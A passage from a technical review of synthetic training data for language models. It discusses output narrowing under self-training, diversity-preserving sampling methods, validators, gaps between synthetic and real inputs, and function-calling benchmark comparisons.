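The first cause is the sampling error described earlier. A kind of output that makes up one in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of 1,000. If each round uses a new sample of that size and the student fits it exactly, the chance that this kind has disappeared after five rounds is about 73%. Neural networks do not fit their data this exactly and may keep a little probability on outputs they have not seen, so the real loss is probably slower.

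Validation also shifts the data toward easy problems. Suppose a student makes ten attempts at each of 100 problems, of which 80 are easy and 20 are hard. It succeeds on 80% of its attempts at the easy problems and 5% of its attempts at the hard ones. On average, the validator accepts 640 answers to easy problems and 10 to hard ones. Hard problems were 20% of the questions but are only about 1.5% of the training examples, even though the validator made no mistakes.

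Training can also make a model's outputs less varied without any change in the data. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the pretrained Gemma-2-2B on 30,000 rephrased versions of human-written mathematics problems. At several points in training, they sampled 100 solutions to each test problem. The model produced fewer different answers and sequences of calculations as training continued, until most of its probability was on a single solution per problem. The researchers suggest that the model overfits and becomes more confident than its accuracy justifies.

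Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. Dang and colleagues analyse a simple case with several equally good strategies and one bad one. They prove that standard methods end up using only one of the good strategies if nothing penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. The strategy that happens to come up more often gets more reward, which makes it come up more often still. With a penalty, the good strategies keep their original proportions, as the selection formula predicts. Training doesn't make the model more varied than it was at the start, with or without the penalty.

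Niklaus and colleagues found template collapse, or repetitive phrasing, in web pages rewritten by Qwen3. This shows that a generator's outputs can lack variety even before it is retrained on them.

### Better at 8 attempts, worse at 64

The effect of narrowing depends on how many attempts the model gets. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@8 of 99.6%. A model that always solves the first problem and never the second also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@8 is still 50%. Retraining can raise the average success rate while making success rates more uneven across problems, so that pass@1 rises and pass@k falls at large k.

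This happened in Strozzi's string-editing experiment, where the validator is an exact interpreter. If a program refers to a position outside the string, the interpreter returns an error instead of moving to the nearest valid position, which would make some wrong programs look right. The first model was the pretrained Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on programs from the script. It was then trained for two rounds on its own accepted programs. Strozzi used only the current round's data in each round so that any collapse would be easy to see.

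The test tasks came in two sets of 200. The easier set used programs with up to three parts, as in training, and the harder set allowed up to four. The model saw only two of each task's examples.

| Model | Easier, pass@8 (%) | Easier, pass@64 (%) | Harder, pass@8 (%) | Harder, pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 46.0 | 68.0 | 38.0 | 57.5 |
| After two rounds | 53.0 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 52.5 |

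Strozzi repeated the whole process four times with different random seeds. In all four runs, the first model overtook the retrained one at 64 attempts on both sets of tasks. It led by 6 to 13 tasks on the easier set and 7 to 15 on the harder one. On the easier tasks, going from 8 attempts to 64 raised the first model's score by 22 percentage points but the retrained model's by only 8.5.

The average gain at pass@8 across the four runs also shrank between the first round and the second, from 7.2 to 1.9 points on the easier tasks and from 5.1 to 2.8 points on the harder ones. Strozzi concludes that self-training "amplifies" (makes rare correct programs more common) but does not "compound" (produce gains that build on one another).

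During self-training, the number of different correct programs per solved task in the training data rose from 2.79 to 4.05, while the number of tasks the model could solve in 64 attempts fell. A developer who measured variety only in the training data would have missed the narrowing of the model's outputs.

Narrowing also leaves a selector fewer differing outputs to choose from. Strozzi trained a second model to choose among programs that fit both visible examples. Before self-training, using this model increased the share of easier tasks solved by 9.1 percentage points, compared with simply picking a program that fit. All of the gain came from tasks where these programs disagreed on hidden examples, which became rarer as self-training continued.

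This result comes from only one model, one small programming language and two rounds. The comparison is with the fine-tuned first model, not with Qwen3-4B as downloaded. That first model had learned from the script's programs, including some that no model could have found, while later rounds contained only tasks that the student had solved. So part of the loss may come from dropping the script's data. Adding some of it back in each round would test this, and would take almost no extra effort in this task.

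### Old ability or new ability

The main contrary evidence is ProRL (2025), an NVIDIA study of prolonged reinforcement learning by Liu, Diao and colleagues. As Strozzi describes it, ProRL trained a model on a varied set of tasks for thousands of steps, limiting how far it could move from a reference copy of itself and periodically resetting that copy. The model's pass@k rose at every k, and it solved some problems that the original never solved in any number of attempts tested. It also solved graph-colouring problems of sizes not in its training data.

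The two results can both be right. Strozzi's model had two rounds of fine-tuning and no incentive to explore, and Strozzi accepts that this method may be unable to produce any new abilities. Yue and colleagues (2025) found a result consistent with Strozzi's in reinforcement learning, where the trained models beat their originals at small k but lost to them at large k. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, interpret the two studies together as showing that prolonged training can partly extend what a model can solve.

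Wu and Raghunathan found another way past a plateau. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on hard, human-written mathematics problems until it stopped improving, then continued the training with a validator that wrote comments on each attempt. The validator had learned to write these comments by comparing attempts with reference solutions. First-attempt accuracy without comments rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on test problems that the original model had failed in all 32 attempts, and from 36.7% to 47.7% on somewhat easier problems. The same amount of extra training without comments brought no gain. This result does not contradict Strozzi's, because comments carry far more information than a yes or no.

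Neither a rise in pass@1 nor a measured success rate of zero before training is enough to show that a model has gained a new ability. After 32 failures in 32 attempts, a true success rate as high as 9% is still plausible (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). After 64 failures the upper end is 4.6%, and ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures. Strozzi's data contain false zeros of this kind. Some task types scored zero when the test set held only three to five tasks of each, but the first model solved 5% to 38% of tasks of those types in a larger sample.

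A convincing test would therefore show that the trained model can solve, in a few attempts, tasks that the original model fails in thousands. These should include whole types of task that are missing from the training data. Another check is the probability that the original model assigns to the trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues measured this and found that the successful solutions were within the original model's usual range.

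Whether a model solves a problem also depends on the prompt, since it may fail when asked directly and succeed when asked to plan first. Whether training adds a new ability or makes an existing one more reliable matters less to a user who can make only a few attempts, because cutting the attempts needed from 3,000 to three is useful either way.

### Asking for different approaches

Ordinary sampling often produces the same approach in slightly different words. Gurung and colleagues have the student plan several approaches before answering. In Verbalized Sampling, the student lists approaches with estimated probabilities. In GROOT, it draws up a tree of decisions, such as which algorithm and then which data structure, and picks different paths through it. The student then answers the problem once per approach, with that approach given as an instruction. The training example contains only the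 original problem and the answer, and the team discards answers that mention the instruction.

The student was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a pretrained and post-trained model, and the problems were existing programming competition problems with tests. Gurung and colleagues kept only problems that the student had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. With four attempts at each of 1,833 such problems, GROOT solved 155 at least once, compared with 42 for ordinary sampling and 60 for ordinary sampling at a higher temperature.

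The next table gives averages over two benchmarks that the team did not train on, again limited to problems that the original model rarely solved.

| Training data | pass@1 (%) | pass@8 (%) | pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary sampling, 4 attempts, correct answers | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary sampling, high temperature, 64 attempts, correct answers | 0.3 | 2.1 | 7.9 |
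| GROOT, 4 attempts, correct answers | 1.4 | 6.7 | 15.5 |
| GROOT, 4 attempts, wrong answers | 1.1 | 5.0 | 12.8 |
| Verbalized Sampling, 4 attempts, correct answers | 1.8 | 7.6 | 17.5 |
| Verbalized Sampling, 4 attempts, wrong answers | 1.1 | 5.4 | 14.8 |

Both planning methods tripled or nearly tripled pass@64 without an outside teacher. On rarely solved problems from the training collection's own test set, four ordinary attempts produced a milder form of Strozzi's pattern, with pass@8 rising from 3.6% to 4.9% and pass@64 falling from 21.9% to 19.8%. GROOT raised pass@8 to 14.1% and pass@64 to 30.5%.

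This may have happened because training taught the student to plan without a prompt, rather than because it gained new abilities. The student could already solve more problems when prompted to plan. Learning to plan unprompted would also explain why pass@1 rose, which variety alone would not.

The results for wrong answers are surprising because Zhou, Jiang and colleagues found that wrong programs reduced the benefit of training roughly in proportion to their number. The amount of data may explain much of the difference. Four ordinary attempts per problem solved 42 problems, giving at most 168 correct answers, while GROOT's attempts produced thousands of wrong ones. Gurung and colleagues matched the sizes of the training sets only in a second task, planning the next passage of a story, where they scored each plan by how much it helped a model predict the real passage. After training on GROOT's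 worst plans, the student found a good plan within eight attempts for 7.5% of passages, compared with 6.8% after training on good plans from ordinary sampling and 10.6% after training on good GROOT plans. Variety helped, but much less than in the programming table, and the quality of the plans clearly mattered too.

Using a much larger teacher did not make up for a lack of planning. With a higher length limit for answers, a student trained on correct answers from ordinary sampling of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached a pass@64 of 13.4%. Students trained on their own planned answers reached 20.1% with GROOT and 22.8% with Verbalized Sampling.

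The advantage partly survived reinforcement learning. Afterwards, pass@64 was 18.0% for the GROOT student, 16.0% for the Verbalized Sampling student (which had lost 1.5 points), and 11.4% for a student that went straight to reinforcement learning. With a different model, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, all the starting points ended up at about the same level, and the planned data only sped up the improvement.

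### New problems with an exact check

Another way to keep the data varied is to change the questions. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) did this with Verus, a tool that proves properties of Rust programs. Each problem is a formal specification of the inputs a program must accept and the conditions its output must satisfy. Unlike a set of unit tests, Verus accepts a program only if it meets the specification for every allowed input.

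The process trains a student model, the pretrained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, starting from 274 specifications derived from human-written problems. A language model proposes new specifications after seeing examples labelled by how often the student currently solves them. The student makes ten attempts at each specification, and Verus checks them. The team keeps at most one accepted solution per problem and fine-tunes again from the original model. No human-written solutions enter the training data. The table shows results on two other sets of problems.

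| Method | MBPP, pass@1 (%) | MBPP, pass@10 (%) | HumanEval, pass@1 (%) | HumanEval, pass@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with 50 examples, no training | 6.5 | 24.6 | 7.2 | 18.0 |
| Self-training on the original problems | 11.0 | 31.2 | 11.0 | 20.0 |
| Self-training with new problems | 25.3 | 41.5 | 16.2 | 23.1 |
| The same, with the same examples shown to the proposer every round | 20.3 | 37.7 | 14.3 | 21.4 |
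| The same, without checking solutions | 11.3 | 28.9 | 7.8 | 16.4 |

Adding new problems raised pass@10 as well as pass@1 when Verus checked the solutions, but barely helped without that check.

When the proposer's examples changed each round, 45.3% of its problems were unique, compared with 29.3% when the examples stayed the same. But changing them also gave the student 2.26 times as many solvable problems to train on, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Spreading a total of 1,000 new problems over five rounds instead of one raised pass@1 on the original problems from 21.0% to 42.3%.

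Wilf and colleagues measured nothing above pass@10, so their results do not show whether the student would do worse than the original model at 64 attempts. Verus also cannot check whether a specification is worth solving, so a trivial one can pass, much like the mistranslated Lean statements. Still, new problems address a loss of variety that no filter can repair, because the student has not yet narrowed its answers to them. The Godot loop may have benefited similarly, since a student that passes the launch check more often can contribute games for more of the tasks.

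### One answer per problem

Keeping only one accepted answer per problem is simpler and reduces the advantage of easy problems. In the earlier example with 80 easy and 20 hard problems, keeping every accepted answer gave hard problems 1.5% of the data. Keeping one per problem would leave about 80 easy answers and 8 hard ones, raising the hard share to 9%. The other 12 hard problems would still be missing from the data because they have no accepted answer.

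Lee and Liang compared the two policies on mathematics, using Qwen3-4B, which both wrote and validated eight answers to each question. Training on only the first accepted answer to each question raised accuracy on two held-out competitions by an average of 8.4 points, compared with 4.9 for training on all accepted answers. Nearly all of the difference came from one competition, although the average over four validation tests also favoured one answer per question, by 5.0 points to 2.7.

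The balance between easy and hard questions is only one possible reason. Lee and Liang also suggest redundancy and poor answers that the validator missed. Repetition may matter too, because they used the same number of training steps for every dataset, so the student went through the smaller one more often. They measured only pass@1, so the experiment shows that the policy improved accuracy but not whether it preserved variety. Gureja and colleagues found the opposite in programming, where two or five different solutions per problem worked better than one. A developer could limit the number of answers per problem and still keep a few that differ in approach, but neither study tested this.

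### Averaging with an earlier model

Early in fine-tuning, a model is more varied but less accurate, and later the reverse is true. Dang and colleagues combine the two by averaging their weights:

w = ½ · w_early + ½ · w_late.

Averaging the early and late models produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than either of them. In experiments with Gemma-2-2B on school mathematics, the early model was saved after the first pass through the data. The averaged model had higher pass@k and pass@1 than the late model. On competition problems, with several answers sampled per problem and one chosen by majority vote or a scoring model, the averaged model did 5% to 7% better than the late one.

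Averaging the weights made success rates more even across problems, which helps pass@k, and raised the average success rate. Sampling at a higher temperature also made success rates more even, but lowered the average. The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, improving with less data than either the late model or an early one saved when pass@4 peaked.

In a test closer to synthetic-data training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on 114,000 questions with answers from DeepSeek-R1. This time pass@k at large k never fell, though its growth slowed. Averaging the models saved after the third and fifth passes through the data again improved both measures on competition problems.

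Averaging takes little compute, so it is worth trying first if the developer has saved an early model. Dang and colleagues did not test it over repeated rounds of self-training. One way to do so would be to average Strozzi's first and last models and measure pass@8 and pass@64 again. If the averaged model kept the gain at 8 attempts and recovered the loss at 64, the narrowing would be largely reversible without new data.

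## The gap between validated data and real use

A validator checks each example separately, so it doesn't measure whether the dataset as a whole represents the inputs people actually use. For example, it can accept a million string programs that edit names, even though many spreadsheets contain dates.

Synthetic data can differ from real inputs in three ways. Some kinds of input may be missing. For example, AlphaGeometry's first formal language could not express problems about moving points. Other kinds may occur in the wrong proportions. Some inputs may also be cleaner than real ones or phrased differently, as when a script writes every date as "2026-03-01" and users type "1st March".

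### Missing inputs and rare inputs

Suppose 70% of users' tasks involve names and 30% involve dates, but the synthetic data are 95% names and 5% dates. The developer can match the users' mix by weighting each date example by 0.30/0.05 = 6 and each name example by 0.70/0.95 ≈ 0.74. But in a set of 10,000 examples, only 500 different date examples would then carry the weight of 3,000, so generating more date examples would be better.

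The same weights correct a test score. If the student solves 90% of name tasks and 50% of date tasks, it scores 88% on a test set from the generator. With the weights, the score is 0.70 × 90 + 0.30 × 50 = 78%, which is how often it succeeds in real use.

If dates make up 30% of real use but the generator never produces them, the required weight is 0.30/0, which is undefined. The student scores 90% on the generator's test set, but its success rate in real use could be anywhere from 63%, if it fails on every date, to 93%, if it solves them all. Adding more synthetic names would not narrow this range.

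When synthetic inputs are cleaner than real ones, giving more weight to examples with typos can help, but only if the generator sometimes produces them.

### When training on synthetic data provably works

In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) formalize this distinction in theorems about binary classifiers. They assume that the same rule labels real and synthetic inputs, so only the inputs differ.

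In the favourable case, every kind of real input has some chance of appearing in the synthetic data. Let M be the largest ratio between an input's real probability and its synthetic probability, which is 6 in the example with 5% dates. If M is finite, their proof gives

excess error on real inputs ≲ √(M · (ε + rₙ)).

Excess error is the error beyond that of the best possible classifier, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The term ε measures how well the chosen type of model can represent the true label probabilities, and rₙ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples n grows. Real error therefore falls at the same rate as it would with real training data, but from a higher level. If ε is zero, offsetting a ratio of 6 takes 36 times as many examples. This is a worst-case bound, and the increase needed in practice is probably much smaller.

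The guarantee fails if some real inputs can never appear in the synthetic data. A sufficiently flexible class of models then includes a classifier that is nearly perfect on synthetic inputs and wrong as often as possible on the missing ones. No test on synthetic data, however large, can distinguish this classifier from a good one, because the two differ only on the missing inputs.

A model can succeed on synthetic data and fail on real data even when the two look almost the same. Suppose every synthetic text contains a straight apostrophe and every real text a curly one. The two sets differ by only a few characters per text, but no text appears in both. A classifier could label every synthetic text correctly and every real text incorrectly.

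Odunlami and colleagues recover a guarantee by limiting how fast the classifier and the true rule can change between nearby inputs. Suppose the classifier correctly labels a synthetic input with a score of 2, where zero is the boundary between labels. If the score can change by at most 4 per unit of distance, the classifier's label cannot flip within a distance of 0.5, which is its safe distance. The true rule has a similar safe distance, and the smaller of the two applies. Excess error is at most the probability that a real input lies outside the safe distance of every correctly classified synthetic input. A developer usually can't calculate this bound because it requires knowing the true rule.

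The experiments suggest that ordinary training does much better than the worst case. In one, the team trained small networks on points in a disk, labeled by position, and moved the disk away from the real points. When the disk moved across the boundary between the labels, one label disappeared from the training data and the error rose abruptly to the level of guessing. When it moved along the boundary, the typical error stayed well below that level even after the disk no longer overlapped the real points, though results varied widely between runs.

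In a more realistic test, four image generators used captions to make 32,200 copies of photographs of bears and big cats. A classifier could tell the copies from the photographs almost perfectly. The team then created a deliberate worst case by training a classifier on correctly labelled copies and wrongly labelled photographs. Its error rate was up to 0.5% on the copies and 99.25% on the photographs.

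They also trained 90 networks of 14 types normally, using only the copies. Networks that made fewer errors on copies also tended to make fewer on photographs, with an r² of up to 0.92 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). A synthetic test can therefore help choose between models, but the correlation doesn't show how large the error on photographs is.

The main argument also applies to generative models, because a language model picks each token based on the text so far, so each step is a classification with thousands of possible labels. If no training example resembles a user's request, the synthetic data do not directly constrain what the model writes in response.

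The guarantees apply less well to generative models. They assume that one rule determines the right answer, but two users may give the same pair of examples and want different programs. They also require a distance measure under which nearby inputs have similar answers, but adding the word "not" to a request can reverse its meaning. A generative model's output also becomes part of its input, so after an early mistake the model may have to continue from text unlike anything in its training data.

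Pretraining may fill some of the gaps. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning reliably transferred reasoning to rare contexts only if the pretraining data had included them, though a little exposure was enough. A student trained from scratch on synthetic data gets that exposure only if its generator produces those contexts.

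### Random programs and real spreadsheets

RobustFill was an early, encouraging test of a program-writing model on real tasks. Devlin and colleagues trained the model from scratch on 256 million random string programs. The input strings were made of random characters, constrained only so that each program could run.

Devlin and colleagues tested the model on 205 real tasks from Excel spreadsheets. For each task, the model saw four examples and had to get all six remaining ones right. The best version solved 92% of the tasks, the same share as FlashFill, a hand-engineered Excel feature whose developers had used those 205 tasks to build it. Devlin and colleagues suggest that random training data sufficed because the model learned what each operation does instead of what typical data look like.

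The choice of operations also mattered, because about 20% of the tasks needed an operation missing from an earlier system's language, one that extracts the text between two patterns. The best result also relied on a search that considered up to 1,000 candidates at a time and ran them on the visible examples. The model's first choice fitted those examples only about half the time.

To prepare the model for messy inputs, the team added random typos to its training data. When they put typos into the real examples, the model still solved 80% of the tasks, while FlashFill solved 6%. But the test typos were also random insertions, deletions and substitutions, so the test covered only errors the team had anticipated. Other irregularities still caused failures. One program was meant to put hyphens between the words of an address, but turned "223 1stAvenue" into "223-1stAvenue" because the user had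 left out a space.

In *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis* (2019), Shin, Kant and colleagues found much larger failures in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid and handles markers. They retrained an existing model on its original synthetic data, and it solved 73.5% of the matching test tasks. When they kept the test programs but drew new grids with more evenly spread sizes, walls and markers, the model solved only 27.9%.

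The model also failed on some very easy programs. It solved 99.2% of the test programs that consisted only of simple actions, but just 16% of new ones with a single action. The original dataset had excluded every program that had fewer than two actions or never moved the robot. Nested loops were rare but not excluded in the training data, and the model solved 0.64% of the programs that contained them.

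Shin and colleagues corrected the proportions with a second filter, which estimates how common each kind of example is and keeps a smaller share of the common kinds. If one kind makes up 50% of the candidates and the rarest makes up 10%, the filter keeps about a fifth of the common kind and all of the rare kind. Unlike a validator, it evaluates each example in relation to the rest of the data, but someone has to choose which features to balance.

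Training on evenly varied grids raised accuracy on a range of unusual grids from 0–21% to 57–80%. The team also tested the models on 36 real exercises from introductory programming courses. The table shows how many each model solved.

| Grids in the training data | Five examples per training task | One to five examples per training task |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 12 |
| Evenly varied | 7 | 11 |

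The largest gain came from varying the number of examples per task. Every original training task had five examples, while the real exercises always had fewer, often only one. Once this number varied in training, evenly varied grids no longer helped. Shin and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the grids in the real exercises and the original training grids. An even spread is a sensible guess when nobody knows what inputs users will provide, but it may not match real use.

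Even the best model solved only a third of the exercises, partly because many needed longer programs than the synthetic tasks did. In *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis*, Suh and Timen (2020) found that other leading methods also generalised poorly beyond random examples and that existing remedies were insufficient.

### Verified questions that did not work alone

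*S3-R1* (Goel, Udathu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions that need facts from several documents, using up to five searches.

The team started with MuSiQue, an existing collection of questions, and picked the 10,000 on which a trained model was least reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the documents behind each question and wrote a new question about them. It then answered the new question twice, once from the right documents and once from 40 documents found by a keyword search. The validator kept the question if the two answers shared enough words.

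This checks that the question has an answer and that a search can find the evidence, but not whether anyone would ask such a question or whether answering it requires several documents.

Adding the validated synthetic questions to the original ones raised pass@1 from 31.7% to 34.5% on MuSiQue's test questions, and by 4.2 to 9.7 points on three other collections. Skipping validation gave worse results. But training only on the validated synthetic questions produced no learning progress.

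The questions in that run had passed validation, so its failure is not further support for validation, although Goel and colleagues cite it as such. The questions may have been too hard. The model learns from differences in reward between five attempts at each question, so it learns nothing when all five earn the same reward. That may often have happened with questions derived from the hardest originals, although the reward gave partial credit for finding the right documents. Alternatively, Gemini's questions and answers may have differed in style from those in the test, which required an exact match. Training only on synthetic questions derived from easier originals would help to separate the two explanations.

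The result shows that data which help in a mixture may not work alone. Purely synthetic training can still succeed, as it did for RobustFill and AlphaGeometry.

### Adapting to real inputs without answers

Developers often have real inputs but no matching answers. For example, a company may have thousands of scanned parts but no record of how they were designed. Developers can still use those inputs to make the synthetic data more like the data in real use.

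In *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, Li and Ellis (2024) trained a student model, already pretrained on code, on synthetic programs. A language model wrote the programs based on a small set of seed problems, and running them produced the outputs. The student solved 76% of held-out problems from a difficult text-editing collection when the seeds came from that collection, and 59% when they came from an easier one.

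To narrow the gap, Li and Ellis had the student attempt problems from the target collection, then added any programs that worked to the seeds for the next round. This increased the number of problems solved in all three areas they tried, and roughly tripled it in one, drawing shapes with code. But the student improved only on drawings similar to ones it could already manage, whereas a student trained on suitable examples could solve very different ones.

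Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *PLLM*, apply a similar method to computer-aided design. They start from the CAD-Recode model, which Rukhovich and colleagues trained on a million random programs, although the *PLLM* paper gives its training data as the human-designed DeepCAD collection. The target is 75,000 human-designed shapes from ABC, which have no programs attached. Each round has five steps:

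1. The model receives points from the surface of a real shape and writes ten candidate programs.
2. CAD software runs the candidates, and the system keeps the one whose surface is closest to the real shape. If two are almost equally close, it keeps the shorter program.
3. A script edits the chosen program, either adding operations or removing a step that joins, cuts or intersects solids.
4. The software runs the edited program, and the shape it produces becomes the input for a new training example. The edited program is the answer.
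5. The model trains on the new examples and begins the next round.

The fourth step guarantees a correct answer because the program produced that shape. Chamfer distance measures how close two surfaces are, based on how far points on one are from the nearest points on the other, so lower is better. The team also tried simpler ways of making the training examples.

| Training examples | Average Chamfer distance after the last round |
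|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.12 |
| Best program, with the shape it produces | 28.24 |
| Best program, with the real shape | 10.28 |
| Best program, with the real shape, top 20% of each batch only | 22.84 |
| Edited programs, with the shapes they produce | 9.73 |

In Li and colleagues' comparison, real inputs with approximate answers were far more useful than synthetic inputs with exact ones. Training on each unedited program paired with the shape it produces made the model slightly worse, even though every example was correct. Li and colleagues attribute this to the training shapes drifting away from the real ones. Pairing the same programs with the real shapes, which they only approximate, cut the distance between the model's output and the target shape by more than half.

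Keeping only the best 20% of each batch lost most of that gain, because it excluded the shapes the model handled worst from the training data. The edits probably made exact pairs useful again by providing longer and more varied programs than the model generated on its own.

Progress levelled off after four of the six rounds. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model's small set of operations, which the edits do not expand. The overlap in volume between the generated and real shapes rose for two rounds and then fell, because selection was based only on surfaces. The team appears to have measured all this on the shapes used for adaptation, so the results may overstate performance on new parts. The six rounds took 150 hours on four GPUs, mostly to generate and check programs.

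### Measuring the gap

A high validator pass rate cannot reveal any of these gaps, because real inputs play no part in calculating it. If q_k is the share of kind k among the synthetic candidates and a_k is the share of that kind the validator accepts, then

pass rate = Σ q_k · a_k.

The student's success rate in real use is Σ p_k · s_k, where p_k is the share of users' inputs that are of kind k and s_k is the student's success rate on them. The pass rate includes neither p_k nor s_k. A kind with q_k = 0 adds nothing to the pass rate, even if it makes up half of real use.

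One easy check for a gap is to run the student on real and synthetic inputs and compare how often the same validator accepts its outputs. This needs no reference answers if the validator only runs the output. The Zero-to-CAD student, for example, wrote working code less often for human-designed parts than for synthetic ones, which is a clear sign of a gap. But similar rates would not rule out a gap. In the *PLLM* experiment, the model produced programs that ran for 71,784 of the 75,000 real shapes (96%), even though its original reconstructions were poor.

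Another check that needs no answers is to train a classifier to tell real inputs from synthetic ones, as Odunlami and colleagues did. If the classifier is highly accurate, the two sets differ, but the difference may be harmless, such as compression artifacts in images. The inputs that the classifier most confidently identifies as real can show what the generator leaves out.

Measuring success requires test inputs from actual use, with either known answers or people to judge the outputs. These inputs should stay out of both the seeds and the training data. Results also need to be broken down by kind of input, because the average success rate can be 78% even when the rate on dates is only 50%. Pleias found a difference of this sort when it tested its models separately on subjects from outside the seed articles. Each kind of input needs enough examples, because with only 20 date tasks, an observed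 success rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 72%.

In *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?*, Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026) study how to make that decision with few real tests, which can be expensive. They compare a model trained on real data alone with one trained on real and synthetic data, using the same real test inputs for both. One of their methods represents the evidence that the synthetic data helps as a bettor's money. For example, the bettor starts with 1 unit, and the stake is set so that the money grows by half whenever only the model trained with synthetic data is right, halves whenever only the other model is right, and otherwise stays the same.

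If the synthetic data do not help, the money cannot grow on average, and the chance of it ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The developer can stop and accept the data as soon as the money reaches 20 units. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. A faster version assumes that useless data would be equally likely to help or harm by any given amount. If that assumption is wrong, this version can accept useless data more often.

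A developer who trains only on synthetic data has no model trained on real data for comparison, but can use the same test to compare models trained on two versions of the synthetic dataset, such as one with dates and one without.

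## Comparison with larger models trained on broader data

Some of the small models described so far scored higher than general-purpose models many times their size, but most of these comparisons involved other differences besides size and training data. AlphaGeometry also had a symbolic engine, and CAD-Recode kept the best of ten programs per object. Comparing such a system with a model that answers once, without tools, reveals little about the effect of the training data.

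### What to hold fixed

The right comparison depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know whether synthetic data are better than broader data should train the same architecture on each for the same number of tokens, and count the compute the teacher used to write the synthetic data. Pleias did most of this for SYNTH. A developer choosing a model for a job can largely ignore training history and should compare models with the same inputs, tools, number of attempts and cost per answer.

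Companies rarely publish the parameter counts or training tokens of their commercial models, so most comparisons with them cannot control for model size or the amount of training data. Researchers can still state which problems a comparison covers. AlphaGeometry's success rate, for example, is much lower when it includes the problems that the system could not express.

Researchers who compare models can also report answer length, since a model can reason for longer instead of making more attempts. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, put the reasoning model QwQ in a different class from their own phi-4 for this reason. QwQ averaged 124.5 out of 150 on a set of mathematics competitions, but it used four times as many tokens as phi-4 and had more than twice as many parameters. They estimate that each answer required about ten times as much computation.

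### Function calling in 2024

In function calling, also called tool calling, a model might turn a question about the weather into get_weather("Palo Alto", "today"). Liu, Hoang and colleagues at Salesforce built training data for this task in *APIGen* (2024). They collected 3,673 working functions, mostly web services, and had four openly available models write user requests and the matching calls.

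Each candidate had to pass three checks. A program first checked the format and whether the function and its arguments existed. The system then ran the call and rejected it if it failed. Finally, another language model judged whether the result fitted the request, to catch calls that ran correctly but, for example, did only one of the two things the user had asked for.

The pass rate depended heavily on the generator. Each generator produced 40,000 candidates, and 84% of those from DeepSeek-V2-Chat, which has 236 billion parameters, passed all three checks. Only 34% of those from DeepSeek-Coder-33B passed, and most of its rejected candidates were calls that failed when run.

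The students, xLAM-1B and xLAM-7B, started as DeepSeek-Coder models that were already pretrained and instruction-tuned. They were tested on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which then had 2,000 cases. These are some of the scores from June 2024. In "prompt" mode, the model is given instructions for writing a call, while "function calling" is a mode built into the model.

| Model | Mode | Overall accuracy (%) |
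|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Prompt | 87.65 |
| xLAM-7B | Function calling | 85.65 |
| Llama 3 70B | Prompt | 83.88 |
| GPT-4o | Function calling | 82.94 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Function calling | 77.47 |
| xLAM-1B | Function calling | 74.41 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Prompt | 74.29 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Function calling | 63.88 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B, before training | Prompt | 40.41 |

Training more than doubled the larger student's score, but the ranking against the large models is less certain. Changing Claude 3 Opus's mode raised its score by ten points, several times xLAM-7B's lead over GPT-4o. Claude 3 Haiku beat xLAM-1B in five of the nine test categories but scored about a tenth of a point lower overall. GPT-3.5 Turbo also beat xLAM-1B in five categories, but it recognised only 2% of the cases in which no available function was relevant, compared with 72% for xLAM-1B.

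The training data also resembled the test, because Liu and colleagues modelled their four types of request on BFCL's categories, such as choosing among several functions or making several calls at once. The student models had therefore been trained on the test's format, though this doesn't invalidate their scores.

To test the checks, the team put rejected examples back into the training data. Both student models' scores fell, and the smaller model's fell more. A shortage of examples cannot explain the drop, because the training set had grown. In OpenThoughts, by contrast, filtering helped little or not at all. Function calls may be more like the game scripts than like long solutions, since one wrong argument makes the whole call wrong.

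### Where small function-calling models stand now

APIGen produced only single-turn examples, in which the user makes one request and the model responds once. In the fourth version of BFCL, from July 2025, agentic tasks such as web search make up 40% of the total score and conversations with several turns make up 30%, according to LLM Reference's *BFCL*. The skills covered by APIGen's examples now account for at most the remaining 30%.

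Very small models do badly on the longer conversations. *TinyLLM* (2025) reports these BFCL results, including one for a later model in the xLAM family:

| Model | Overall accuracy (%) | Multi-turn accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 62.04 | 35.25 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.49 | 16.88 |
| xLAM-2-1B | 53.97 | 8.38 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.76 | 1.38 |

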